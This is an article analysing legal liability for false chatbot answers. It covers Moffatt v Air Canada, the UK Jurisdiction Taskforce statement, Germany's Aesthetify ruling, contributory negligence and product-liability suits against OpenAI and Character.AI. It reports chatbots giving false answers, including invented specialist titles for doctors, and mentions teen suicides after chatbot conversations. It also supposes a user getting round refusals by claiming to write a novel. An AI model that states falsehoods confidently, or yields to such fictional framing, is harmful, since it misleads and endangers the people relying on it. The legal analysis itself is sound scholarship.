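The decision is weak authority. The tribunal handles small claims informally, and its rulings do not bind other courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The airline relied on its contract terms without producing them, and told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but gave little reason beyond the wrong answer itself. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for what the chatbots on their websites tell people. But *Moffatt* was formally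 a negligence decision, and an airline that produced records of careful testing might have done better.

Air Canada was also a deployer answering a question about its own fares, which no one was in a better position to know, and it published both the chatbot's answer and the webpage that contradicted it. An assistant that gives the wrong tax deadline contradicts the tax authority, which has no connection with the developer. Rivers asked why a customer should trust one page over another. In the tax example, the user has a clear reason to trust the tax authority, because it sets the deadline.

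### Does a general-purpose chatbot speak for its developer?

The taskforce addressed this in its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, published on July 7, 2026. The taskforce is a LawtechUK initiative, supported by the Ministry of Justice, that works to clarify how English law applies to new technology, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Its chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is the most senior civil judge in England and Wales. Technology barristers wrote the statement. Whittaker notes that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

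Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English court has decided whether an AI system can make a statement on behalf of a person or company. The taskforce expects a company to be liable for a careless false output if it presents the chatbot as communicating on its behalf, or if it states or implies that the chatbot's statements are correct. The company could also be liable if it adopts a particular statement as its own. A business with a chatbot on its website usually presents it as communicating on the business's behalf, so Air Canada would probably have been responsible for its chatbot's answer in England too.

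Developers are better placed to resist such a claim. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce thought the developer of a model or application was unlikely to be "making a statement" to the chatbot's users. If that is right, a claim for negligent misstatement against the developer fails whether or not the user was careless. The developer may still make implied representations about how it developed and tested the tool, or about the tool's accuracy. The designer could argue that by offering tax answers at all, the developer implied that it had tested the assistant on tax. She would then have to prove that this was untrue and that she had relied on it, which is harder than proving that the date was wrong.

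The taskforce's view is easier to accept for a company that supplies a model to other businesses than for one that runs an assistant under its own name. OpenAI, for example, decides how ChatGPT should answer and charges many people to use it. Slaughter and May describe a case from the statement in which a person merely passes on material as AI-generated, with no knowledge or belief about it, and so probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. A developer differs from that person because it built the system that produced the answer, even if it knows nothing about that particular answer. An English judge could reasonably decide that this makes the answer the developer's own.

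Even then, the user would have to show that the developer assumed responsibility to her. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, the taskforce suggested in its January 2026 draft that a developer would generally need to know that someone was likely to act on the information for a known purpose. The developer need not know the individual user or exactly what the chatbot told her. On this approach, a company that builds a tax assistant for freelancers is much more exposed to liability than one whose general-purpose model is built for no particular use. This distinction becomes less convincing as developers learn what people use their assistants for. OpenAI, for example, knows that people ask its assistant health questions.

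Jasper Wong, writing in *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers, is more optimistic about users' claims. Wong starts from two 2021 UK Supreme Court decisions, *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* and *Khan v Meadows*, under which an adviser's liability depends on the risk the advice was meant to address. In *Khan*, a doctor carelessly led a woman to believe that she did not carry the gene for hemophilia. Her son was born with hemophilia and autism. The doctor had to pay the costs of the hemophilia but not the autism, because the woman had consulted her only about hemophilia.

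Wong argues that the scope of a chatbot provider's duty depends heavily on what the provider says the chatbot can do. If a company markets an "intelligent assistant", the duty arguably covers information and advice at the level of a human secretary. In the two invented cases, looking up a filing date is ordinary secretarial work, but nobody expects a secretary to know which painkillers are safe with blood thinners. On Wong's comparison, the designer therefore has the easier argument about scope, which is odd because courts are generally more protective of people's bodies than of their money. A developer that promotes its assistant for health questions would widen its duty to cover them.

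Wong considers whether the chatbot's own answers could also define the duty. If every answer counted, a provider would be responsible for legal advice once its chatbot began giving it, even when a user had deliberately manipulated the chatbot. But a provider could exclude the duty through its own drafting if only the contract and the fixed warnings counted. Wong expects courts to avoid both extremes and look at the purpose of everything the provider and the chatbot represented.

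The argument is sensible about how far a duty should extend, but it largely assumes that the provider is answerable for the chatbot's statements, which the taskforce doubted. Wong accepts that the question awaits an authoritative ruling. That may take some time because, as Wong also observes, an individual would rarely find it worthwhile to sue OpenAI over a careless misstatement. The designer's legal fees, for example, might exceed her penalty.

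### What a disclaimer changes

A disclaimer under a chat window may protect a developer less well than the bank's disclaimer protected it in *Hedley Byrne*. The parties in that case were businesses, and the bank had disclaimed responsibility for a single, free reference. English courts have been less willing to accept a company's standard disclaimer against ordinary people. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a woman bought a modest house relying on a valuation that a surveyor had prepared for her mortgage lender, and a chimney later collapsed. The House of Lords held the surveyor liable even though he had disclaimed responsibility, because the disclaimer was unreasonable under the legislation on unfair terms, and because he knew that buyers like her usually relied on the lender's valuation without paying for another.

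That reasoning makes the evidence on over-reliance useful to claimants. A developer that knows most users accept its assistant's answers unchecked will find it harder to argue that any one of them was unreasonable to do so. But the comparison is limited, because a second survey would have cost the house buyer money she might not have had, while the designer could have looked up her deadline for free.

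The taskforce thought that a provider may be less likely to count as the maker of a statement if it clearly presents output as AI-generated and says that it does not review it. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* therefore advises businesses to tell users that a chatbot runs on AI and may be inaccurate. A disclaimer is also one of several factors in whether the user's reliance was reasonable. HSF Kramer lists others from the draft, including how the company marketed the tool, whether it was for consumers or professionals, and what society has come to expect of language models. Those expectations could make reliance more reasonable as models make fewer mistakes, or less reasonable as people hear more about the mistakes.

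The user's own prompts may also matter, because they can show what she understood. If the designer had typed "I know you sometimes get dates wrong, but when is my return due?", the developer would have better evidence that she knew about such errors than any small print could provide.

Wong compares the provider with a human adviser. If someone gives detailed legal or medical advice for a fee, it would be odd for a general disclaimer to remove her duty entirely. The same should hold for an assistant that answers a tax question in full and adds only its standard notice that it can make mistakes. That notice gives the user reason to be cautious in general, but not to doubt the particular date in the answer. In the United States, a court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI*, although the plaintiff in that case was suing for defamation over false output about him.

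### A German ruling in which nobody had to rely

A consumer group can sometimes act against false outputs without finding anyone who believed them. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm, Germany, ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose managing directors are doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The chatbot on the company's website had said, when asked, that the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but they had never completed specialist training. In other answers, it gave them two specialist titles that do not exist.

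Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued under Germany's law against unfair competition. It had to show that the answers were misleading and could lead an average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made, but not that any patient had booked a treatment because of them.

Aesthetify argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and would check the chatbot's answers against the doctors' profiles on the website, which were correct. The court rejected this argument. It knew of no general experience that people treat chatbot answers as needing a fact check, and it thought many people trust them more because machines seem less prone to error than humans. The judges added that the company would hardly have chosen to communicate with customers through a chatbot if customers distrusted its answers. They cited no studies, but the experiments on how often people accept false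 answers broadly support their view.

The court also held that the answers were Aesthetify's own conduct, because the company had deployed the chatbot and had enough control over it. After the association complained, the company easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a keyword filter, so it could have done so before launch. The court left open whether the result would differ if a user had provoked a false answer with a leading question.

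The court ordered the company to stop making these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation, and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. The ruling does not compensate any patient. It was not final as of June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

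Extending it to the tax case would take some argument. The German statute covers conduct directly connected with selling goods or services or with performing a contract for them. Aesthetify's chatbot promoted its doctors and offered appointments. An answer about a tax deadline doesn't promote anything, but if the user pays for the assistant, the answer is arguably part of the service she bought. An association would have a simpler case against a developer that made false claims about the assistant's accuracy.

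### The tax deadline under each test

Suppose first that the designer has seen nothing to suggest a different date. If the developer had deliberately lied to her, her reliance would easily count as justified under fraud law, even though she could have looked up the deadline. Since the developer was only careless, she has to show that a careful person would have relied on the answer.

Her reliance is easier to defend because the question was routine, the answer was clear, and assistants usually get such things right. But a missed deadline costs money, and the tax authority publishes the date for free. *Moffatt* gives her only limited help, because the tribunal reasoned that a customer need not check a company's statements against each other. If the assistant had linked to the tax authority's own page, as Air Canada's chatbot linked to the airline's, her failure to click would be harder to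 excuse than Moffatt's. Without such a link, a court could well find her reliance reasonable. It would be harder, at least in England, to persuade the court that the developer had made the statement and assumed responsibility for it.

If the reminder letter was open on her desk, she would probably lose on reliance alone, because a careful person reads a letter from the tax authority before filing a return. She might lose even under the fraud test. If she had read the letter, she knew that the authority had given a different date. If she had not, she could argue that she had merely failed to investigate, but not reading a letter that is open in front of her is closer to overlooking a horse's missing eye than to not checking the registry across the street.

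Her position would be stronger if she had asked the assistant about the conflict and it had told her that the authority had extended the deadline after sending the letter. That explanation would be plausible, because tax authorities sometimes extend deadlines. A court might still expect her to confirm it with the authority, but the developer could no longer say that she had ignored the letter.

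## Does a careless user lose all compensation, or only part of it?

If the man who ignored the warning on his painkiller box sues over how the developer designed or tested its assistant, the developer can raise his carelessness as a defense, called contributory negligence. In most places, if the defense succeeds, he loses only part of his compensation.

The defense matters only once the user has proved his case. If the developer owed him no duty, took reasonable care or did not cause the bleeding, it pays nothing, no matter how careful he was. A&O Shearman says the defense may reduce damages where a developer "is liable". A developer can deny liability and raise the defense as a fallback, but a judge who reduces the award has already decided that the developer failed in its duty to the user.

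### The old rule: any carelessness defeats the claim

The usual starting point is *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), a decision of the English Court of King's Bench. Forrester had put a pole across part of the road while repairing his house. Butterfield left a nearby pub at eight on an August evening, rode off as fast as his horse could go, hit the pole and was badly hurt. A witness said there was still enough light to see the pole from a hundred yards. The trial judge told the jury to find for Forrester if a rider taking ordinary care could have seen and avoided it. The jury found for Forrester, and the King's Bench refused a new trial.

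The judges gave different reasons. Bayley thought the accident was entirely Butterfield's fault. Lord Ellenborough treated the pole as Forrester's fault but held that Butterfield also had to show that he had taken ordinary care. On Ellenborough's reasoning, an injured person can claim only if they took ordinary care, much as someone who sues over a false statement must have reasonably relied on it.

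If the painkiller box had a plain warning, the man only had to look to see the danger, as with a pole in good light. If the box had no warning, he could have discovered the danger only by going to look for it, so even under the old rule he could argue that he had taken ordinary care.

Litigation Letter's *Contributory Negligence* notes that before 1945, even slight carelessness by the claimant defeated an English claim, however great the defendant's fault. Judges made some exceptions to this rule. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), a man had left his donkey on a public road with its forefeet tied, but he could still recover from the driver who ran it over because the driver could have avoided it. American courts called this the "last clear chance" rule. It would rarely help chatbot users, who usually have the last chance to avoid the harm themselves because they read the answer before acting on it.

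In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, a user who was even slightly careless can still lose all compensation in an ordinary negligence claim. The District of Columbia applies the same rule, with some exceptions.

### From a complete bar to a percentage

The *Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945* abolished the rule that a claimant's own fault defeats the claim. Under section 1, the court instead reduces the damages by an amount it considers "just and equitable", given the claimant's share of responsibility for the damage.

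The court must also record the total damages the claimant would have received if he had not been at fault. In the medicine case, the judgment would state the man's full loss and then the deduction. A deduction of 30 percent divides the loss between the man and the developer but does not reduce the developer's duty of care, so the developer owes the next person who asks about painkillers the same care as before.

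According to the legal scholar Jenny Steele, an early draft of the reform would have apportioned liability among everyone whose fault had caused the loss, making them all potentially liable to one another. The Act instead only reduces the claimant's compensation. That makes sense for a careless chatbot user, who has injured himself and not the developer.

In the United States, most of the change came later, state by state. California's negligence statute makes an exception for injuries that victims bring on themselves, and for about a century the state's courts treated that exception as barring all compensation. In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), the California Supreme Court decided that the statute did not prevent it from dividing the loss instead.

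States that divide the loss follow one of two main rules. Under *pure comparative fault*, the injured person recovers the loss minus his share of the fault, however large that share is. About ten states use this rule, including California and New York. Most states use *modified comparative fault*, which reduces his compensation in the same way but gives him nothing once his share reaches a cutoff at or just above half. Florida switched from the pure rule to the modified one for most negligence claims in 2023, and Louisiana switched in 2026.

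### The medicine case with a $100,000 loss

Suppose the man's bleeding costs him $100,000 in treatment and lost earnings, and a court finds the developer careless. In one version, the court assigns him 30 percent of the fault because he ignored the warning on the box. In the other, his doctor had also told him never to take that painkiller, and the court assigns him 60 percent.

| Rule | Award if he is 30% at fault | Award if he is 60% at fault |
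|---|---|---|
| Complete bar (Virginia) | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative fault (California) | $70,000 | $40,000 |
| Modified comparative fault (Texas, Georgia) | $70,000 | $0 |
| UK Act of 1945 | $70,000 | $40,000 |

If he were exactly half at fault, he would receive $50,000 in Texas, which bars a claim only when the injured person's share is above 50 percent, but nothing in Georgia, which bars it at 50 percent. Raising his share from 50 to 51 percent would cost him the whole $50,000 in Texas but only $1,000 in California. Developers therefore have much more to gain from blaming the user in a state with a cutoff. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died after mixing drugs, sued OpenAI in California. If they prove their case, they could recover something even if a jury put most of the fault on their son.

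Courts set the percentage reduction by rough judgment. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, says the reduction depends on how much the injured person was at fault and how far that fault contributed to the harm. Neither can be measured precisely. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind her school minibus into the path of a car. The Scottish trial judge put her share of the blame at 90 percent, the appeal court at 70 percent and the UK Supreme Court at 50 percent. On a $100,000 loss, she would have received $10,000, $30,000 or $50,000, depending on the court.

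A user who fails to check an answer is more like a passenger who doesn't wear a seat belt. The passenger didn't cause the crash but failed to protect herself from someone else's mistake. In *Froom v Butcher* (1976), the English Court of Appeal suggested reducing damages by 25 percent if a belt would have prevented the injuries altogether, by 15 percent if it would have made them considerably less severe, and not at all if it would have made no difference.

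The man would not have bled if he had heeded the warning on the box, which suggests a reduction of about 25 percent. A court might go higher because he ignored a warning about the exact danger and took the tablets himself. It might go lower because the assistant had just told him that the combination was safe. A 30 percent reduction is therefore plausible, but 60 percent would probably require more, such as the doctor's instruction. If the box was blank, there might be no reduction.

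### Why a liar cannot use the defense

A developer that lied gets none of these deductions. Section 545A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the summary of American law discussed earlier, allows the victim of a fraudulent misrepresentation to recover even if they were careless in relying on it.

The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping Corporation* (2002), which Law Gazette's *Banking law* summarizes. The bank had promised to pay for a cargo of bitumen if the seller shipped it by October 25, 1993. The shipment was late, so the seller's managing director, Arvind Mehra, arranged for a shipping document with a false date. The bank did not know the date was false and paid $1,155,000.

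Standard Chartered had not behaved well either. It knew that some of the documents had arrived after the deadline, but it paid anyway. It then told a second bank, from which it expected reimbursement, that they had arrived on time. The second bank refused to pay because of other errors in the documents, which Standard Chartered had missed.

The House of Lords held Mehra personally liable for deceit and refused to reduce the damages. Lord Hoffmann agreed that the bank had been careless. But under the 1945 Act, a claimant's conduct counts as "fault" only if it would have supported a defense of contributory negligence without the Act, and carelessness was no defense to deceit. It made no difference that the bank had also paid because it wrongly thought it could hide the late documents. *Fraudulent Misrepresentation by Company Director* quotes Lord Hoffmann's explanation that once someone has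 relied on a lie, the law "simply ignores the other reasons why he paid".

An earlier English case gave a moral reason for the exception. According to Maitland Chambers' *Nationwide Building Society v Thimbleby & Co* (1999), a fraud victim has only been careless of its own interests, so a court has no reason to reduce what the fraudster owes. The same argument would apply to chatbots. Suppose the developer had falsely advertised that pharmacists checked every answer about medicines, and the man had relied on that. The warning on the painkiller box would not have told him that the advertisement was false. If he proved deceit, he could recover the full $100,000, even if a court would have assigned him 60 percent of the fault in a negligence claim.

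### When the speaker was only careless

American law is less settled when the false statement was an honest but careless mistake. Section 552A of the Restatement denies recovery to a careless listener, but it dates from 1977, when many states were still replacing the complete bar with comparative fault. Courts then had to decide whether careless reliance should only reduce the damages.

In *Gilchrist Timber Co. v. ITT Rayonier* (1997), a land buyer had relied on the seller's mistaken information about zoning. The Florida Supreme Court held that the buyer could still sue even though an investigation would have revealed the truth, but that a jury could reduce the damages if a reasonable buyer would have investigated.

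This overlaps awkwardly with the requirement that the user show her reliance was justified before anyone divides the loss. A jury might think the designer was broadly entitled to trust the assistant but should have noticed something odd in its answer. If her penalty was $1,000 and her share of the fault was 30 percent, she would receive $700 under comparative fault and nothing under section 552A. If the letter was on her desk, her claim might fail before a jury divided the loss.

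English law is more generous to people who believed what they were told. In *Gran Gelato v Richcliff* (1992), reported in full in Estates Gazette's *Gran Gelato Ltd v Richcliff (Group) Ltd and others*, a company took a lease of almost ten years on a London shop to sell Italian ice cream. Its landlord, Richcliff, was also a tenant of the building. Before signing, the company's solicitors asked whether anything in Richcliff's own leases could interfere with its use of the shop. Richcliff's solicitors replied, "Not to the Lessor's knowledge". But the leases allowed the building's owner to take it back for redevelopment after about five years, and the owner later did so.

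Richcliff argued that the ice cream company and its solicitors had been careless in signing without seeing those leases. The judge, Sir Donald Nicholls, was surprised that the solicitors had not advised against this, and he accepted that the defense of contributory negligence was available in principle. But he did not reduce the damages, because the company had done exactly what Richcliff intended by relying on the reply. He said it would take "a very special case" to reduce damages in those circumstances. Richcliff had to pay about £25,000, but not for the shop fittings, because the business had failed for other reasons.

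The Court of Appeal took a similar view in *Taberna Europe CDO II Plc v Selskabet AF 1.September 2008 in Bankruptcy* (2016). An investment company had paid about €26 million for a Danish bank's debt after the bank said it had 57 million kroner of non-performing loans. The investor said the true figure was about 3.5 billion kroner. The bank argued that a prudent investor would have made more enquiries. The trial judge would not reduce the damages on that ground, and the Court of Appeal saw no reason to interfere. Its view was provisional because the bank won on other points. One was a disclaimer saying that no one should rely on the information, which the court thought an experienced investor would have read. A disclaimer may therefore defeat a claim even where the claimant's failure to investigate would not have reduced the damages.

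Under *Gran Gelato*, the outcome for an English chatbot user depends on whether the developer intended people to act on the answer without checking it. The developer can cite its notice that the assistant makes mistakes, and the user can cite the direct answer she received and the company's advertising of the product. Richcliff's solicitors were answering a formal enquiry about one property, so their intention was clearer than that of a company whose assistant answers questions on almost anything. The user would also have to show that the answer was the developer's own statement, which the taskforce doubted.

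A paying user may sometimes avoid the defense by suing under her contract. In *Gran Gelato*, Nicholls followed an earlier ruling that the 1945 Act applies only if the defendant's conduct is a civil wrong such as negligence, whether or not it also breaks a contract. Few developers are likely to promise that every tax deadline will be correct, but if the designer's subscription did, she could sue for breach of contract without proving carelessness, and the court could not reduce her damages under the Act.

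### What the UK taskforce expects

The taskforce's draft statement did not consider contributory negligence, but the final version of July 2026 has a section on it, according to Mishcon de Reya. The defense can reduce liability but never remove it, as the taskforce stresses. A careless user in England can still lose her whole claim, however, if she has to prove reasonable reliance and cannot.

The law firm Stevens & Bolton quotes the taskforce's example of the driver and the dangerous route in more detail. An AI system suggests a route across soft, tidal sands. The driver, who is not using it for business, knows of the likely hazard but crosses the beach anyway, and the vehicle gets stuck. If he claims the cost of recovering the vehicle, the taskforce thinks a finding of contributory negligence "would seem appropriate", but it does not say how large the reduction should be.

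This can be reconciled with *Gran Gelato*. Although the driver also did what the system suggested, he knew about the hazard, whereas the ice cream company had only failed to look for one. A man who read the warning on his painkiller box and took the tablets anyway is therefore like the driver, and a man whose box had no warning is more like the ice cream company. A man who never read the warning on his box falls between the two.

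The taskforce draws a broader principle from this example than the example supports. Under that principle, the defense would apply when a user relies on AI output although it is "obvious that the consequences of an AI error will be serious". But someone can know that an error would be serious without having any reason to suspect one. If most people on blood thinners know that a bad drug combination can kill them, the principle, read literally, could reduce the damages of a man with a blank box. A court would do better to ask what he could easily have done about the risk, such as calling a pharmacist.

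The taskforce's other examples are users who do not follow an AI system's instructions and warnings, or do not step in when errors first appear. It expects the defense to matter most in commercial settings. Charlie Morgan, a partner at HSF Kramer, reports in *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?* (2026) that a non-commercial user may generally be less likely than a commercial one to be found careless, depending on the facts. Shoosmiths identifies the section's main themes as the type of user and how far the user verified the output.

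There are good reasons to expect more of businesses. A company can test a tool before using it, train its staff and have someone review the results. It may also see enough output to notice that the tool keeps making the same mistake. A person who asks one question about a painkiller can do none of this.

The distinction is less clear for the self-employed designer. She uses the assistant for her business, but she has no compliance department and may know no more about tax than an employee does. Treating her tax return as a business matter would help her bring a claim under section 552 of the Restatement in the United States, but in England it could lead a court to expect more care of her and award her less. It would be fairer to consider what she could realistically have checked, which in her case was a published date.

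### California's rule against blaming the AI

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on October 13, created the rule that a defendant cannot blame its AI system for acting autonomously. DLA Piper connects the rule with the arguments of Air Canada and Aesthetify, which both tried to treat a website chatbot as a third party.

The California Federation of Labor Unions and others supported the bill, while the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*. On September 2, 2025, the state Senate amended the bill to make clear that defendants keep their other defenses, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316*. The final text, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, allows evidence about causation, foreseeability, and comparative fault.

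In the medicine case, the developer could not escape liability by arguing that the assistant came up with the answer on its own. It could still argue that the man ignored the warning on the box, and a jury that agreed could reduce his award from $100,000 to $70,000. The first argument, if it succeeded, would leave him with no one to sue, whereas comparative fault divides the loss among people and companies that can bear it. The statute also seems to prevent a developer from asking the jury to assign part of the fault to the assistant.

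The statute does not make developers liable for every false output. The man must still prove that the company was careless, and the company may still argue that it could not have foreseen such an answer. That argument can come close to the forbidden autonomy defense, since a developer might say that no one at the company could have predicted its model's behavior. Courts will have to decide when this is real evidence about foreseeability and when it just restates the autonomy defense.

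## Can a developer treat over-reliance as misuse of its product?

The developer has more to gain from calling the man's conduct misuse than from calling it careless. If he was careless to ignore the warning on his painkiller box, that would usually only reduce his compensation, but if he misused the assistant in a way the developer could not have foreseen, the developer may pay nothing. The developer would argue that the assistant is for drafting, explaining and looking things up, and that nobody should take tablets based on its answers alone.

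Misuse is a defense in product liability law, which can require even a careful company to pay damages under a rule called strict liability. That law applies to chatbots only if they are products, and American courts have not settled whether they are. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If judges agree, the company avoids strict liability but can no longer use the misuse defense in its usual form, and the user's behavior matters only as it would in any negligence claim.

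### Is a false answer a product or information?

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), Wilhelm Winter and Cynthia Zheng ate wild mushrooms after checking them in *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, which had bought copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the publisher. The book's paper and binding were a product, but they were not defective, and the judges refused to extend strict liability to the ideas in a book, partly because the threat of liability could discourage people from sharing ideas. The negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no general duty to check the accuracy of its books.

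The same court had already held Jeppesen strictly liable for misleading aeronautical charts, which pilots use to land when they cannot see the ground. In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), the figures on a Las Vegas chart were correct, but its two drawings of the approach appeared to share a scale when one covered fifteen miles and the other three. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), Jeppesen was liable for a crash in Alaska even though it had accurately copied a faulty government procedure. That year, a California appeals court also treated a chart as a product in *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen*, where the chart had left out the highest hill near an airport in New York State.

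The judges in *Winter* explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software might also count as a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

A chatbot's reply is prose, like the mushroom guide, but it can also be used like a chart. The man on blood thinners named two drugs and wanted a result to act on, as a pilot does. If a dedicated drug-interaction checker had displayed "no interaction", a court could easily compare it to a faulty compass. It would be odd to treat the same error as mere information because the software put it in a paragraph. The developer can reply that its assistant also writes poems and political arguments, and that strict liability for some sentences would make the assistant cautious about all of them. The negligence part of *Winter* helps the developer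 less, because the publisher only distributed someone else's book, while the developer built the system that composed the answer.

The leading American ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with role-playing chatbots on Character.AI, and she sued. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expression within it.

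Conway also considered whether the constitutional right to free speech protects chatbot output. She allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech, according to National Law Review. A summary by Tech Justice Law, a group that represented Garcia, goes further and treats the output as unprotected, but Conway decided only that the company had not yet shown that it was protected. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

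Under Conway's distinction, a claim that the sentence "the two are safe together" was false looks like a complaint about expression, and a claim that the developer should have made the assistant look up drug combinations in an official source looks like one about the app. A developer could fairly call the second claim a relabeled version of the first, because the injury is the same. But the second claim requires the man to identify something the developer could have built differently, not just point to a wrong answer.

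OpenAI is now disputing in several courts that ChatGPT is a product. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered a group of California suits to proceed together (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, and whether ChatGPT is a "product or service" was a central question, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In federal litigation over a school shooting in Canada, OpenAI argued in November that ChatGPT is a changing online service, not a fixed, tangible product, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). It made a similar argument about a university shooting in Florida, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). Those cases concern violence,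 but a ruling that ChatGPT is not a product would also help OpenAI against patients.

In its filings in the California group of cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". If a court accepted that description, it would defeat the product liability claims, according to National Law Review. Negligence claims could still survive. In 2023, a California judge held that social media platforms were not products but allowed users to sue over negligent design. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts that verdict and argues that the state should still extend product liability to such features, so that injured users would not have to prove negligence.

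### What would make a chatbot defective?

California has two tests for a defective design, which its Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. In that case, a loader became unstable on sloping ground, and falling lumber hit the operator as he tried to get away. The trial judge had told the jury to consider only the machine's intended use. The Supreme Court held that jurors must also consider uses the maker could reasonably foresee.

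The consumer test is hard to apply to the medicine case. The developer can argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, so consumers expect an occasional false answer. The man can argue that people expect occasional errors about film dates, but not a confident assurance that a dangerous pair of drugs is safe to take together.

Under the second test, once the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury can consider how likely and serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost the company, and what drawbacks it would have had for users. Having the assistant consult an official source on drug interactions would probably have few drawbacks for users. Refusing every question about medicines would also have prevented the bleeding, but it would deprive everyone else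 of correct answers. The man's case is therefore much stronger if he proposes the first change.

A false output does not by itself prove that the design was defective. If no feasible assistant would have done better than 999 correct answers in 1,000, the developer has a good argument that the remaining error is unavoidable. A user might instead call the error a *manufacturing defect*, the category that covers a single exploding bottle in an otherwise sound batch. Taking care does not excuse a manufacturer from responsibility for such a defect. The comparison is weak, though, because the same software produced both the right answers and the wrong one.

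A well-designed product can still be defective if the maker fails to warn of a danger that it knew or could have known about. The injured person generally has to show that a proper warning would have prevented the harm. The experiments on general warnings suggest that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" protects users very little, which weakens the developer's defense. But they also suggest that a larger version of the same notice would not have saved the man, so he would do better to argue that the developer should have put a warning about blood thinners beside the answer itself.

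The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* allows a seller to assume that people will read and follow an adequate warning. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability is stricter, and generally does not let a warning replace a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. Under that rule, the small print would not excuse the developer if it could have prevented the false answer by consulting an official source.

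### When misuse excuses a maker

*Foreseeable misuse* is use that goes against a product's instructions but that the maker should expect and design for. It normally does not excuse the maker. In *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson Corp.* (1972), a metal catch in a bread truck broke during a collision, and the trays behind the driver pushed him through the windshield. The defendant argued that a collision is not a normal use of a truck. The California Supreme Court answered that makers must account for collisions because collisions are foreseeable.

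This rule reflects what each side can know. A company that sells thousands of products can predict that some drivers will crash and some tired people will misread a label, even though none of them plans to. It can also change the design once for everyone. If careless use always excused the company, it would have little reason to protect the people most likely to get hurt.

Misuse is hard to prove under California's standard jury instruction, because the company must show that the product was used in a way so "highly extraordinary" that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that this use should count as the sole cause of the harm. Suppose the man had told the assistant that he was writing a novel and needed a fictional doctor to approve the painkiller, and had then taken the tablets himself. The developer would have a plausible misuse argument, because the man would have got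 the false statement by hiding what he wanted. That argument would be weaker if the developer knew that many users told such stories to get around refusals.

Failing to check an answer is a much more ordinary lapse. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, a user's failure to discover a defect, or to guard against the possibility of one, is no defense to strict product liability. Many states have since treated such carelessness, which would include over-reliance, as comparative fault and let juries reduce the award for it, as California did in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978).

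### How OpenAI has used the defense

OpenAI raised misuse as a defense in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in August 2025 after his suicide. The company denied that ChatGPT caused the death and said that any harm came at least partly from Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as Futurism quotes it. The case is not mainly about false statements, however.

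OpenAI also pleaded that Raine had broken its terms of use, which prohibited asking about self-harm. TechSpot reports that the company cited a clause under which users agree not to rely on output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* reports that OpenAI also raised comparative fault as a defense.

The clause about a sole source of truth nearly makes over-reliance a breach of the rules. A designer who copied a tax date from ChatGPT without checking it would arguably break that clause. But a breach can still be foreseeable, and a company would hardly write such a clause unless it expected people to rely on the output alone. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Raine had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management. His objection also bears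 on foreseeability, since a company can foresee a kind of conversation that its own product keeps going.

### The Winters lawsuit

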